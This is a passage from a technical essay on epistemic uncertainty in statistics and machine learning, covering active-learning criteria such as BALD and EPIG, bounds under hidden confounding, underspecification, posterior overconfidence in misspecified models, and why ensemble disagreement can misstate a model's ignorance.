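A popular rule for choosing data, *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), would choose the error-free measurement. BALD maximizes the mutual information between a new label and the model's unknowns, regardless of what the model is for. The corrected rule maximizes information minus redundancy, so it chooses the noisy measurement of the relevant bit.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process to show that BALD can collect unlimited information without improving the predictions that matter. The predictions of interest are at inputs between 0 and 1, and the observations are at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². With M = 100, the hundred observations each provide about half a bit of information about the function, or about 50 bits in total. But the nearest observation is 99 units from the region of interest,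 so the function's values in that region are practically independent of it. As M grows, the information about the function goes to infinity while the information about the predictions of interest goes to zero.

Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), chooses the input whose label is expected to be most informative about the outcome at a typical target input. It often predicted better than BALD in their experiments, especially when the pool of candidate inputs included many irrelevant ones. In one experiment, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure inputs for it to choose.

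Young presents the subtraction as missing from information-gain rules. This is true of BALD, but *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) had already proposed a rule that takes BALD's score and removes any information that would remain unknown after learning the labels of a test set. EPIG often agrees with the corrected rule too. If the outcome at the query is independent of the data once J is known, the value of an observation simplifies to

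I(Z; Y*)

again given the existing data. This is EPIG's score for a single query. Young's formula adds something new only if that independence fails.

### Can data from the same source increase uncertainty?

If J is unidentifiable from the current source, another observation from that source provides no information about J. The first term of the formula is then zero, and the redundancy term cannot be negative. Young concludes that more data from the same source never reduce the epistemic term on average, and that in some models they increase it.

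The main evidence comes from a Gaussian process example. The training inputs lie between −3 and 3, and J determines which of two distributions the function comes from. The two distributions are identical in that range, so data from it cannot show which one the function came from. Outside the range, the function's typical size stays the same under one distribution but grows by 0.25 for each unit of distance under the other, making it 25% larger at x = 4.

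At x = 4, the average epistemic term rose from 0.01154 nats with two training points to 0.01446 nats with 32, increasing at each of the four steps. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, given 2,000 simulated data sets for each of ten random seeds. But the total increase of 0.0029 nats is about 0.4% of the entropy of a fair coin flip. At x = 8, the term was 0.1155 nats at every sample size, and Young calculates that any increase would be on the order of e⁻²⁵.

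The epistemic term increases at x = 4 because the two distributions' predictions overlap less as data are added. With little data, both distributions predict a wide bell curve centred near zero. More data near the edge of the training range narrow both curves. The centres also move apart, because one distribution always predicts a value 1.25 times as large as the other. The outcome at x = 4 would then provide more information about which distribution is correct, and that information is the epistemic term.

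The epistemic term rises here even though the data do not make the prediction worse, because it covers only uncertainty about J, the choice between two distributions. In Young's decomposition, uncertainty about the function itself, given J, is part of the aleatoric term. More data cannot increase the total entropy of the outcome on average, so the aleatoric term must fall by at least as much as the epistemic term rises. If the epistemic term also covered uncertainty about the function, it would not rise on average.

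Young's definition of a predictive problem rules out an increase because it requires the outcome at the query to be independent of the data once J is known. The value of an observation is then I(Z; Y*), which is never negative. In the hidden-bit example, further data from X = 0 have zero value. The Gaussian process does not meet the independence requirement, because someone who knows J can still learn about the function at x = 4 from its values near x = 3. Young's claim that a system wastes its budget by collecting more of the same data is therefore right for the hidden bit but too strong for the Gaussian process, where such data improve the prediction.

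Young gives another example that fails the same requirement. Let J and Y* be independent fair bits, and let a sensor Z report whether they differ. Before the sensor reading, J provides no information about Y*, so the epistemic term is zero. Once Z is known, J determines Y*, which raises the epistemic term to log 2. The blood marker example described earlier has the same structure, with J representing which disease has high marker values. Measuring the marker was progress even though it raised the epistemic term.

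### Hidden confounding

Medical records often have the same limitation as data from X = 0. They show what happened to treated and untreated patients, but not what would have happened to the treated patients without the treatment or to the untreated patients with it.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients receive a treatment. Of these, 80% recover, compared with 30% of the untreated patients. The average effect of the treatment is the recovery rate if everyone received it minus the rate if nobody did. It would be 0.5 if the two groups were alike. But there may be *hidden confounding*, for example if doctors give the treatment mainly to patients who are likely to recover anyway, for reasons the records don't contain.

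Charles Manski worked out in 1990 what the records imply without any assumption about how patients come to be treated. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out, the calculation splits each recovery rate into a part that the records show and a part that they don't. If everyone received the treatment, the recovery rate would be

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (rate among the untreated, had they been treated)

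The unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total is between 0.4 and 0.9. If nobody received it, the rate would be

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (rate among the treated, had they not been treated)

which is between 0.15 and 0.65. The lowest possible effect is 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25, and the highest is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. At the low end, the treatment would help none of the untreated patients, and everyone in the treated group would have recovered without it. At the high end, it would cure every untreated patient, and nobody in the treated group would have recovered without it.

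A larger sample gives more precise estimates of the ends of this interval but does not bring them closer together. The standard error of each end is about 0.014 with 1,000 patients and about 0.0004 with a million. The interval is always 1 wide because each unknown rate contributes half. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that it also always contains zero, so without further assumptions, records of this kind can never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

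The interval covers every logical possibility, including some that no doctor would believe. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran used similar worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the treatment never harms anyone, the effect here must be between 0 and 0.75. If doctors in effect choose patients at random, it is 0.5. But the records cannot confirm either assumption.

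As with the hidden bit, two explanations could account for the records. In one, treated and untreated patients are alike, and the treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery from 30% to 80%. In the other, the treatment does nothing, and doctors give it to patients with mild illness, who recover 80% of the time anyway, but not to those with severe illness, who recover 30% of the time. Both explanations predict exactly the same records, so more records never change the odds between them.

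A doctor now considers treating a patient of the kind who usually goes untreated. The chance of recovery is 80% under the first explanation and 30% under the second. If the explanations are equally plausible, the predicted chance of recovery is 55%, with a predictive variability of 0.0625 and a mutual-information term of 0.13 nats, no matter how many records the hospital has.

A small experiment could settle the matter. If the hospital treated ten randomly chosen patients from the usually untreated group and eight recovered, the result would favour the first explanation by about 209 to 1. The uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, but here the mechanism differs in who receives the treatment, not in the population.

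### Underspecification

In machine learning, important predictions can also remain unsettled when nothing is hidden. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. The drug study is a simple case, since models that fit patients taking both drugs equally well can disagree about patients taking only one. Similarly, a neural network may rely on any of several features that occur together in its training data, so its behaviour on inputs where they don't occur together depends on arbitrary details of training.

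D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

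A mismatch between the two kinds of image that affects all the copies in the same way could explain the low average, but not the differences among the copies. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the training data contain too little information to determine how a model should treat pixelated images. They recommend *stress tests*, which check a model's behaviour on inputs chosen for a particular purpose. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) develops this idea by looking for the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. In the hidden-bit example, the equivalent is a single label at X = 1.

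Underspecification also affects comparisons between systems. By one estimate, 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that their method outperformed another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this estimate leaves out variation among random seeds. Including that variation raises the evidence needed to support such a claim.

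*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) tests more directly whether additional data from the same source help in speech recognition. The study adapted a pretrained speech model with six random seeds, using 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. All six started from identical weights, so random initialization did not cause the differences. Turning off dropout removed little of the variation in fairness between groups of speakers, which suggests that the order of the training examples caused most of it.

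Ginjala and colleagues focused on fairness, which they measured by the gap in error rates between groups. When the training data grew from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the standard deviation of this gap across seeds rose by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce it. Expanding the data to 960 hours by adding more difficult recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures, but not all. This step increased both the amount and the variety of the speech, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. A separate comparison with the number of recordings held fixed was inconclusive.

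Six seeds are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the spread depends on the training procedure as well as on what the data leave undetermined, so the factor of 1.37 does not measure epistemic uncertainty. The results do show that using more than four times as much data from one source does not always reduce the variation between runs in a system's behaviour on other data, even when the runs perform almost identically on that source.

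## Wrong models that grow confident with more data

In the hidden-bit example, the observer knew nothing about the query, and the epistemic term rightly stayed high. With a wrong model, the epistemic term falls toward zero as data accumulate, even though the prediction stays wrong.

A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters represents the true process. In the earlier example, the coin is fair, but the prior rules out any heads probability θ above 0.4. With enough flips, nearly all of the posterior lies just below 0.4, and its variance is close to zero.

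### The least bad setting

The posterior concentrates on the setting with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if every setting is wrong, because that setting's likelihood grows relative to the others as data accumulate. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 nats at θ = 0.4 and 0.087 at θ = 0.3, so after a thousand flips the likelihood ratio would typically be about 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of 0.4.

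Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the posterior's limiting shape. Suppose that a single setting θ* has the lowest divergence, the prior is positive around it, and the model meets conditions similar to those for correct models. With n observations, the posterior approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

1 / √(nV)

where V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*. If the model is correct, θ* is the true value and V is the Fisher information. The width therefore shrinks at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong.

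*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior also concentrates in this way in models with infinitely many parameters. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave. Approximate updating doesn't avoid the problem either. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei) proves that variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, centres on the same setting.

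If two settings are equally close to the truth, chance variation in the data determines which one becomes more probable. Suppose a model of a fair coin allows only two values for the probability of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong values.

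### A straight line through a parabola

Suppose the truth is y = x² + noise, with a noise variance of 0.01 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. The model is a straight line plus normal noise of unknown constant variance. The best line is the one with the smallest average squared vertical distance from the curve. Its slope is 0 because the curve is symmetric about zero, and its intercept is the average of x², which is 1/3. At x = 1 the true mean is 1, so the line's prediction is too low by 0.667.

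The estimated noise variance approaches the average squared distance between the observations and the line:

0.01 + (1/5 − 1/9) = 0.0989

Here 1/5 is the average of x⁴ and 1/9 is the square of 1/3. After n observations, predictive variability at x is about 0.0989(1 + 3x²)/n. At x = 1 this gives:

| Observations | Epistemic standard deviation | Systematic error | Error divided by standard deviation |
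|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.667 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.667 | 106 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.667 | 1,060 |

About nine tenths of the estimated noise variance comes from the curve rather than from noise, so the model's error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Shahmoradi (2018), in *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy*, notes that researchers often confuse the two because they can affect an analysis in the same way. Someone who trusted the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty here would conclude that only noise remained and stop investigating.

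The total uncertainty matches the squared prediction error averaged over inputs, 0.099, but it is wrong at most individual inputs. The average squared error is 0.454 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 0.577, where the line crosses the curve.

The data are overwhelming evidence against the line. Its divergence from the true curve is 1.15 nats per observation, so ten observations would typically give a likelihood ratio of about 95,000 to 1 in favour of the curve. The posterior cannot reflect this evidence because it assigns probability only to lines.

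The epistemic standard deviation of 0.0063 is slightly too small even as a measure of uncertainty about the best line. Across repeated studies of 10,000 observations, the prediction at x = 1 would vary with a standard deviation of 0.0074. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that such mismatches are general and can be extreme. In their example, the model assumes that measurements have variance 1 around an unknown mean. If the actual variance is 9, a range containing 95% of the posterior probability includes the true mean in only about 49% of studies.

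The best line also depends on where the inputs fall. If they had ranged only from 0 to 1, the best line would have been x − 1/6, and the prediction at x = 1 would have been 0.833 instead of 0.333.

### Bias in neural networks

A neural network can fit a parabola, but Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that networks can make the same mistake. Their ICML 2026 position paper, *Position*, claims that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out bias and that each method captures only part of the variance.

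Bias here means the gap between the truth and the average prediction of networks trained on many data sets from many random starts. *Approximation error* is the part that occurs because the model cannot represent the truth, as with the line. The rest is *estimation bias*, which can occur even when the model can represent the truth. It comes from limited data and from regularization, which uses techniques such as weight penalties and early stopping to keep a network from fitting noise.

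Many networks output both a mean f̂(x) and a noise variance σ̂²(x), and learn both by maximizing the likelihood. If f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the expected estimate is

E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

The squared error of the predicted mean thus inflates the aleatoric estimate. For the parabola, if the predicted mean stayed at 1/3, the noise estimate at x = 1 would be 0.454 instead of 0.01. The likelihood also divides each squared error by the estimated variance, so errors count for less in training where the estimated variance is high. Regularization makes predictions less sensitive to the particular training data, which lowers the epistemic estimate.

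The other claim concerns variance. Predictions vary between training runs because the data differ and because random choices in training differ. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = E_D[Var_γ(f̂)] + Var_D(E_γ[f̂])

Here D is the data set and γ stands for the random choices, such as the starting weights. Jiménez and colleagues call the first term procedural uncertainty and the second data uncertainty. An ensemble whose members all train on the same data measures only procedural uncertainty.

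### Two experiments

Jiménez and colleagues tested both claims on simulated data from

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

with inputs between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven oscillations with little noise. Above 0.4 it is simple but noisy. The researchers fitted an ensemble of ten networks and seven other methods to 50, 100 and 500 points.

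The ensemble missed the oscillations and estimated high noise where there was almost none, with low epistemic uncertainty in the same region. With 100 points, its average bias was 0.147, which implies an average squared bias of at least 0.022, about three times its epistemic variance of 0.007.

To measure the full variance, the researchers drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. They also approximated this procedure with real data, predicting the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips from 14 inputs. They divided 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The individual methods used 1% of the trips. The average epistemic variances were:

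| Method | Simulated, 100 points | Simulated, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full variance across networks | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
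| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around a single set of trained weights. The eighth method, in which one network learns to output its own epistemic uncertainty, gave 0.003 and 0.013 on the simulated data.

For the taxi trips, procedural uncertainty was 0.0096 out of a total uncertainty of 0.0129. The ensemble gave 0.0083, which is close to the procedural part but below the total, as expected from the second claim.

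### How far the two claims hold

The results support the second claim for ensembles, but they don't show that every method underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Estimates from the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were far too high on the simulated data. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the underlying process. That explanation is plausible, because with 100 points Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's noise estimate was off by 7.9 on average, while the true standard deviation never exceeds 1. But the explanation also undermines their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

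The second claim also isn't an objection to exact Bayesian updating. In a large sample from a correct, regular model, the posterior is about as wide as the spread of estimates across data sets, so it already includes data uncertainty. The two widths differ when the model is wrong, as they did for the line (0.0063 and 0.0074).

The evidence that bias persists is weaker than the paper suggests. According to its appendix, additional data do not correct the inflated noise estimates in the difficult region. But going from 100 to 500 points reduced the ensemble's average bias over the whole test set from 0.147 to 0.100, and the average error in its noise estimate from 0.235 to 0.122. Only about 18 of every 100 points fall in the difficult region, which has seven oscillations, so a shortage of data explains much of the failure there.

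Estimation bias can also shrink faster than the spread. With a uniform prior, the estimate for a coin with θ = 0.9 is too low by 0.8/(n + 2) on average. After 1,000 flips the bias is 0.0008, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.0095. This is not guaranteed for a trained network, because the strength of regularization may change with the data set and training may stop before it finds the best function.

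In the taxi experiment, the ensemble's noise variance estimate was negligibly inflated on average, at 0.1222 compared with 0.1218 for networks trained on all the trips. The gap was larger where predictions were less accurate, which supports the claim for those inputs. But the networks trained on all the trips may also be biased, and the comparison would not reveal any bias they shared with the ensemble.

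Jiménez and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation from the truth, which includes bias. One could instead treat bias as an error rather than an uncertainty, and so not fault a measure of uncertainty for leaving it out. Even under that definition, someone who relies on the measure could be misled, because a prediction can be badly wrong when its epistemic uncertainty is low.

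Their conclusion that a complete estimate is "fundamentally unattainable" goes too far for some problems. They argue that methods have no access to the true distribution, but repeated measurements can reveal part of it. A hundred measurements of the parabola at x = 1 would have a variance of about 0.01 and an average near 1, which would separate the noise from the line's error. This requires repeating an input, which is rarely possible with photographs or patients.

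### Modelling the error

Engineers who fit computer simulations to measurements often add a term for the simulation's own error. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this form in 2001:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here z is the measurement, η is the simulation's prediction, θ is its parameters, and δ is the *model discrepancy*, an unknown function with a Gaussian-process prior. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding δ when the gaps between measurements and predictions form a smooth pattern. For the line through the parabola, the gaps are positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

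Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) tested the approach on a simple machine that converts effort x into work. Ideally the work is βx, with β = 0.65, but friction reduces it to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The model leaves friction out. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these estimates of β without a discrepancy term, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
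|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With efforts of 2 to 6, the estimate is 5 standard deviations too low after 11 observations and 17 after 91. With efforts of 0.1 to 2, the estimate happens to be almost right after 31 observations, but more data make it worse.

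When O'Hagan adds the discrepancy term, the posterior for β becomes much wider and stops narrowing around a wrong value, although it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are accurate and improve with more data. But when the training data only cover efforts up to 4, more data do not improve the prediction at an effort of 6.

The drawback is that β is no longer identifiable. For any value of β, the discrepancy

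δ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) − βx

reproduces the machine exactly. Unlimited data would determine the sum βx + δ(x) but not how much of it to attribute to β.

Knowledge about friction can restore identifiability. O'Hagan required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. β then equals the slope of the machine's output at zero effort, which ideal data would reveal. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind.

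Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, prove that in their single-parameter version of the model, fixing the average discrepancy in advance is enough to identify the parameter. For the simple machine with efforts from 0 to 4, their default assumption of a zero average would give β = 0.575, while the correct average, −0.151, would give 0.65. Assuming a zero average only over efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction matters little, would give 0.639. We cannot tell from the measurements which assumption is right.

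Simulations of blood pressure show similar benefits and drawbacks. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified model to data from a more complete one. Without a discrepancy term, the fit overestimated the measurement noise, and the overestimate grew with the difference between the two models. With the term, the noise estimate was accurate. In *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), adding the term produced posteriors that covered the true physical parameters for every simulated person, but some of these posteriors were very wide.

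### Flexible models

The alternative is a model flexible enough to include the truth. Suppose we fit polynomials to 10,000 observations of the parabola, with a flat prior on their coefficients. The systematic errors and epistemic standard deviations are:

| Polynomial | Error at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Error at x = 2 | Standard deviation at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0.667 | 0.0063 | 3.667 | 0.011 |
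| Degree 2 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Degree 10 | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | about 460 |

The degree-10 polynomial includes the true curve, so it has no systematic error. Its predictions are less precise than the degree-2 polynomial's, with a standard deviation nearly four times as large at x = 1. Within the range of the data, they are still close to the truth. Outside that range, small uncertainties in the coefficients of the high powers of x make its predictions extremely uncertain. It would need over a billion times as much data from the original range to match the degree-2 polynomial's precision at x = 2.

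Neural networks with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Jiménez and colleagues therefore expect approximation error to vanish for many networks and consider estimation bias the more important problem. But a flexible network can still be built on other wrong assumptions. A network with a normal noise model is misspecified if the real noise is skewed, and one trained as if repeated records of the same patient were independent will be too confident.

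Outside the training range, a network's design also influences its predictions. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. After learning the parabola y = x² between −1 and 1, it might continue at a slope of about 2 and predict roughly 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. If copies trained from different random starts all continue the same way, their predictions will agree closely even though they are all wrong.

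## Disagreement between trained models as a measure of ignorance

Agreement between trained networks does not show that they are right, because they can all continue a curve in the same wrong straight line. Ensemble disagreement is still a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The usual justification, given by Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, is that epistemic uncertainty is high when several hypotheses are probable and lead to quite different predictions. This works if the ensemble members are draws from the posterior, but ordinary training doesn't draw from a posterior. It starts each copy from random weights and adjusts them until they fit the data, so the spread among the copies depends partly on how they were started and trained.

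### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two coins, one known to be fair and the other equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both, and the total uncertainty is the same (a variance of 0.25, or 1 bit of entropy). No test that looks at single flips can distinguish between someone's predictions for the two coins.

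Predictions for two flips of the same coin do differ. The last column shows a coin whose heads probability θ has a uniform prior:

| | Fair coin | Trick coin | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Covariance of the flips | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The covariances equal the epistemic variances calculated earlier for these beliefs. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. Once θ is known, the flips are independent and each has mean θ, so the average of their product is E[θ²]. Subtracting the product of their separate averages gives

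Cov(y₁, y₂) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ)

The same argument applies to any model in which outcomes are independent once the weights are known. Predictive variability at an input is the predicted covariance between two separate outcomes there. A *joint prediction*, which assigns probabilities to several outcomes together, therefore contains information about epistemic uncertainty that a prediction for one outcome lacks.

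Ensemble disagreement is a third quantity that can differ from both total uncertainty and predictive variability. Suppose each member of an ensemble picks one of the two hypotheses about the trick coin at random and predicts either 0 or 1. The disagreement will be about 0.25, as it should be, although in a five-member ensemble there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the members pick the same hypothesis and the disagreement is zero. If every member instead predicts 1/2, the disagreement is always zero. The average prediction is about 1/2 in a large ensemble of the first kind and exactly 1/2 in the second.

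### When the difference affects decisions

Suppose someone has 100 flips, may choose either coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. The best strategy is to flip the trick coin first, keep flipping it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This produces 74.75 heads on average, compared with 50 for always flipping the fair coin. A person who knew only the probabilities for single flips would have no reason to try the trick coin first.

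Joint predictions can also matter when there is no chance to learn between choices. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films to a customer, where the goal is for the customer to enjoy at least one. Two types of customer are equally common. The first type almost certainly enjoys film A and almost certainly dislikes film B, and the second type has the opposite tastes. The first type has a 73% chance of enjoying film C and a 50% chance of enjoying film D, and these probabilities are reversed for the second type.

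A and B are the best pair to offer, because almost every customer will enjoy one or the other, while a customer offered C and D has about a 13% chance of enjoying neither. Predictions for each film separately would favor C and D, at 62% each against 50% each for A and B. The service needs the joint prediction to find the best pair, because it doesn't know the customer's type, which affects whether they enjoy each film.

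Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for decisions of this kind. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian joint prediction to the approximate one, in nats. Acting on the approximate prediction then gives an expected reward at most √(2d) lower than acting on the exact one. A divergence of 0.005 nats, for example, limits the loss to 0.1. The divergence must be measured over all the outcomes that affect the reward together, so an accurate prediction for each film separately isn't enough.

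### Disagreement left over from initialization

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* calculates ensemble disagreement exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples. The model predicts x · w, the sum of each feature times its weight. Each model in the ensemble starts with random weights of mean 0 and variance α², and training reduces the squared error on noiseless examples until the model fits them perfectly.

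The gradient of half the squared error, which determines how training changes the weights, is

Σ (xᵢ · w − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Now split a query x into a part that is a combination of training inputs and a remainder, x⊥, that is perpendicular to them. The data determine the first part's contribution to the prediction, so every copy agrees on it. The remainder contributes x⊥ · w₀, where w₀ is the copy's starting weights. The variance across copies is therefore

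disagreement = α²‖x⊥‖²

A Bayesian with a prior variance of τ² for each true weight gets a similar formula. Noiseless data determine the same part of the prediction and leave the belief about the rest unchanged, so

predictive variability = τ²‖x⊥‖²

Suppose a model has two features and is trained on one example, with input (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 in every copy. The second weight stays where it started because its feature is zero. At the query (1, 1), each copy predicts 3 plus its own starting value for the second weight. If α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the disagreement is 0.01 and the predictive variability is 1, so the ensemble understates the variability a hundredfold. With α = 10, it would overstate the variability a hundredfold. More examples with a second feature of zero would not change the disagreement or the predictive variability in either case.

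People usually choose α, a setting of the training procedure, to make training work well, so it need not match what anyone believes about the true weights. In this example, a small weight penalty makes the mismatch worse because it pulls the second weight toward zero in every copy. With enough training, the disagreement disappears, even though nobody has learned anything about the second feature.

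Young checked the formula with 60 features and 20 examples, training ensembles of 256 copies at 11 values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The measured disagreement differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the Bayesian variance only where α equalled τ. The formula does not apply exactly to real networks, because they are not linear and training changes their hidden features as well as how those features are combined. But the mechanism does not depend on a large α or a poor fit, and the ensemble here fits its training data perfectly.

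### Adding randomness on purpose

In 2018 Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed *randomized prior functions*, which fix this problem. Each copy's prediction is the sum of a trainable function and a random function that training never changes, so the trainable function has to correct the random function's errors on the training data.

In the two-feature example, let the fixed function have weights p₁ and p₂, each drawn with variance τ², and let the trainable weights be w₁ and w₂. Training brings w₁ + p₁ to 3, so the prediction at the query (1, 1) is 3 + w₂ + p₂. Its variance across copies is α² + τ², or 1.01 with the numbers above. If the trainable weights start at zero, the variance is τ². When the training outcomes are noisy, each copy also needs to be trained on outcomes with its own random noise added, since otherwise the ensemble would leave out the uncertainty caused by the noise in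 the original outcomes.

This method still depends on choosing τ well. If the right value is 1 and someone chooses 0.1, the variance is again about a hundred times too small when the trainable weights start near zero. But the assumption is now an explicit prior that people can discuss and vary, instead of a side effect of how training starts.

Osband and colleagues tested the method alongside other approximations on simulated yes/no problems. A randomly generated network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons determined the probability of each label from two input features. The methods trained on 1 to 1,000 examples at three levels of noise, then predicted either one new label or ten labels at ten different inputs. The loss is the average divergence from the true probabilities, so even an exact Bayesian answer would usually score above zero:

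| Method | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with randomized priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling by Langevin dynamics | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss for ten labels should be about ten times its loss for one. The ordinary ensemble did almost no better, so disagreement among its members added very little useful information about how the labels were related. Randomized priors reduced the loss by a quarter. Langevin sampling, which draws weights from an approximate posterior by adding noise to training, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

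The researchers then used the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. At each step, the system drew one candidate model from its approximate posterior and took the action that looked best under that model. After 50,000 steps, methods with a lower ten-label loss had lost much less reward. The one-label loss did not correlate significantly with the reward lost. The researchers left out the sampler because it was too slow.

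These problems favoured the networks because the process generating the data had the same form as the models. The benefit of randomized priors was also largest with few examples, and 100 examples is a lot in two dimensions. Osband co-invented the method, so an independent comparison on harder problems would be useful. Still, ordinary ensembles are popular partly because they are supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, and they failed to do so on this simple task.

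### Agreement on a hedge

Disagreement can also vanish because training works too well, when a network trains on many tasks, each with its own hidden facts, and learns to predict from the data given for a new task. Young studied this with the noisy version of the hidden-bit example, in which a label at X = 1 equals the bit J 90% of the time and labels at X = 0 are uninformative.

Each training task had a new value of J. The network received twelve labels from X = 0 and had to predict a label at X = 1. Since J was 1 in half of the tasks and the twelve labels contained no information about J, the best prediction was always 1/2. A network that always predicted 0.9 would have an average logarithmic loss of 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicted 1/2. Training therefore pushed every copy of the network toward predicting 1/2.

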